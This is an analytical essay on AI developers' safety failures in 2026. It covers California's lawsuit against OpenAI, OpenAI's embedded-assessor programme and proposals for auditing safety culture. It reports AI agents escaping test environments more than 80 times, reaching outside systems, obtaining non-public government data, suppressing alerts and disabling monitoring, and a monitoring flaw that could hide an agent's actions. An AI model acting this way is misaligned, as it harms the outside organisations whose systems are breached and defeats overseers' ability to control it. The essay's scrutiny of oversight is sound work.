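In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also reached outside systems during misconfigured tests. Its account of 31 August resembled OpenAI's in both the warnings that had been dismissed and the remedies. A headline accompanying ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the misconfigurations behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to one outside testing firm, Irregular. If that is right, the division of work may have been part of the problem, since developer and contractor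 could each assume that the other had checked the barriers.

People at both companies saw a warning and discounted it, which makes it less likely that something peculiar to OpenAI's culture explains the July attack. Competition could have hurried both companies, or they could share the same habits because staff often move between them. The comparison is rough because it relies on Anthropic's own account of its reviewers and OpenAI's own account of its responders.

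### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports two claims. The state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its work and by letting agents into other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, which in California law means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

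In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta said the July attack was to be expected from a company whose culture, in his view, puts growth and fast model development ahead of safety. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

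Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that the company ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. The Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cites two OpenAI publications from the autumn. One disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and the other reported that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

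OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI took misbehaviour by its models seriously and had worked extensively and transparently to address it since July, publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards. He added that the company would keep working with the attorney general's office. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

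OpenAI's report gives some support to the allegation about missed signs, since the company accepted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The allegation about priorities is much harder to prove. Staff who let a test continue on 27 June may have put growth first, but they may equally have misunderstood what they saw. A message urging colleagues to restart the tests by 7 July to meet a launch date, if one were found, would support Bonta's version. OpenAI's report mentions no such deadline, and METR's seven questions did not cover the matter.

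The figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret too without knowing how many tests were run, since OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone. A developer that searched its records less thoroughly would have fewer incidents to report, the same difficulty that Edmondson met with drug errors. Pusateri's defence is also open to question, because a problem common to every developer may mean that they are all careless.

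The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter far more than the penalties.

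The lawsuit could also produce better evidence about culture than any investigation so far. If it goes ahead, the state can demand internal messages and question staff under oath, including those who were on call in June. A settlement might keep most of that material private. Other states are pressing for information too. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that it had joined a coalition of 15 states.

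### The first embedded assessors

On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four organisations would supply embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access to its internal models, records and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outsiders "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that promise.

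The table draws on ITPro's article, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
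| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |

OpenAI will give the assessors access to much that outsiders normally cannot see, including, depending on the task, unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR may set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI and METR also plan a broader review of the company's monitoring, but have not yet agreed on its scope.

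Sydney von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers dismissed in the autumn after disputes over outside contacts, recalled that auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access in his last week. He had asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised more. Balesni has a grievance against OpenAI, and Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing the company. But OpenAI's published terms support much of the criticism. The company replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

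OpenAI has reasons to be careful, because internal messages contain trade secrets and private conversations, and assessors may also work for rivals. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes stricter conditions in an earlier trial, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose devices never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary in which the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

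Apollo's terms on publication are better. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, which lets it make a disagreement public. Resolving a disagreement would require someone outside both organisations with the authority to rule on contested redactions.

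The rules on employees' statements are much tighter. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what. The rule protects the company from rumour. It does little harm when Apollo can test the model itself, but far more when the only evidence is what people remember.

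If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Someone who wanted to raise a concern in private would have to let the company know about it first. OpenAI has dismissed three researchers over what it called mishandling of information, so some staff may decide that raising a concern isn't worth the risk.

The approved list matters more than the number of interviews. Suppose 12 of the 200 people on a project know that managers ignored a warning. An assessor who interviews 20 people chosen at random has about a 73% chance of meeting at least one of the 12. If OpenAI chooses the 20, the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the assessor cannot tell what it is. The assessor could miss all 12 even if OpenAI did not intend to hide anything. For example, it might recommend the colleagues who know most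 about the models, when the warning had gone to other people.

### Whether outsiders can audit a culture

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A second assessment that Transluce hopes to carry out in early 2027 comes closest. Transluce would then receive information on how test results influence release decisions. Apollo will also see records of how staff intervened in training and which behaviours the monitors flagged. The assessors may therefore learn something about OpenAI's safety culture, although nobody has asked them to study it.

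In January, months before the summer's incidents, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed broader audits that would examine a developer as a whole, on the grounds that danger comes from the way models, equipment and management interact. Auditors would test models, read governance records and interview staff, and would check the company against its own policies, the law and the best practice in its industry. They would periodically re-examine things that change slowly, including safety culture, and carry out extra reviews after serious incidents.

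Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest of four levels, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organisation. OpenAI's assessors have some of the access required at the second level, but the company still decides whom they can meet and which staff statements it will confirm. The second level is meant to reduce this kind of dependence on the company's word.

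The proposal also sets conditions for independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. In the current programme, OpenAI chose all four organisations and, according to Mother Jones, often approves individual team members too. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is evidence of its independence, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest.

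Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work if auditing spread. That is a reason to ask whether these organisations are the right ones to examine a culture, but not a reason to reject the proposal. Their staff are mainly experts in AI models, whereas judging whether junior engineers are afraid to speak requires skills closer to Vaughan's or Edmondson's. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could fill gaps in their expertise by hiring subcontractors or forming consortia.

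A more basic objection to auditing culture is that companies can rehearse for it. If auditors ask whether staff feel free to raise concerns, managers will make sure everyone knows the right answer. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Auditors would do better to follow particular warnings through the company than to ask about attitudes. For the alert of 27 June, they could establish who saw it, what those people already knew about the events of May, who had the authority to stop the test and what they expected to lose by stopping it.

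Auditors could draw 50 alerts at random from the past year, including ones that no disaster followed, and check how often staff let the activity continue and how often that was the right decision. They should not study only the alerts that came before a disaster, because any warning looks clearer once people know what followed. Doing the same at several developers would also give outsiders the list of warnings they need to compare the companies' caution. Auditors would need the internal messages in which staff discussed each alert, which OpenAI's assessors do not have access to.
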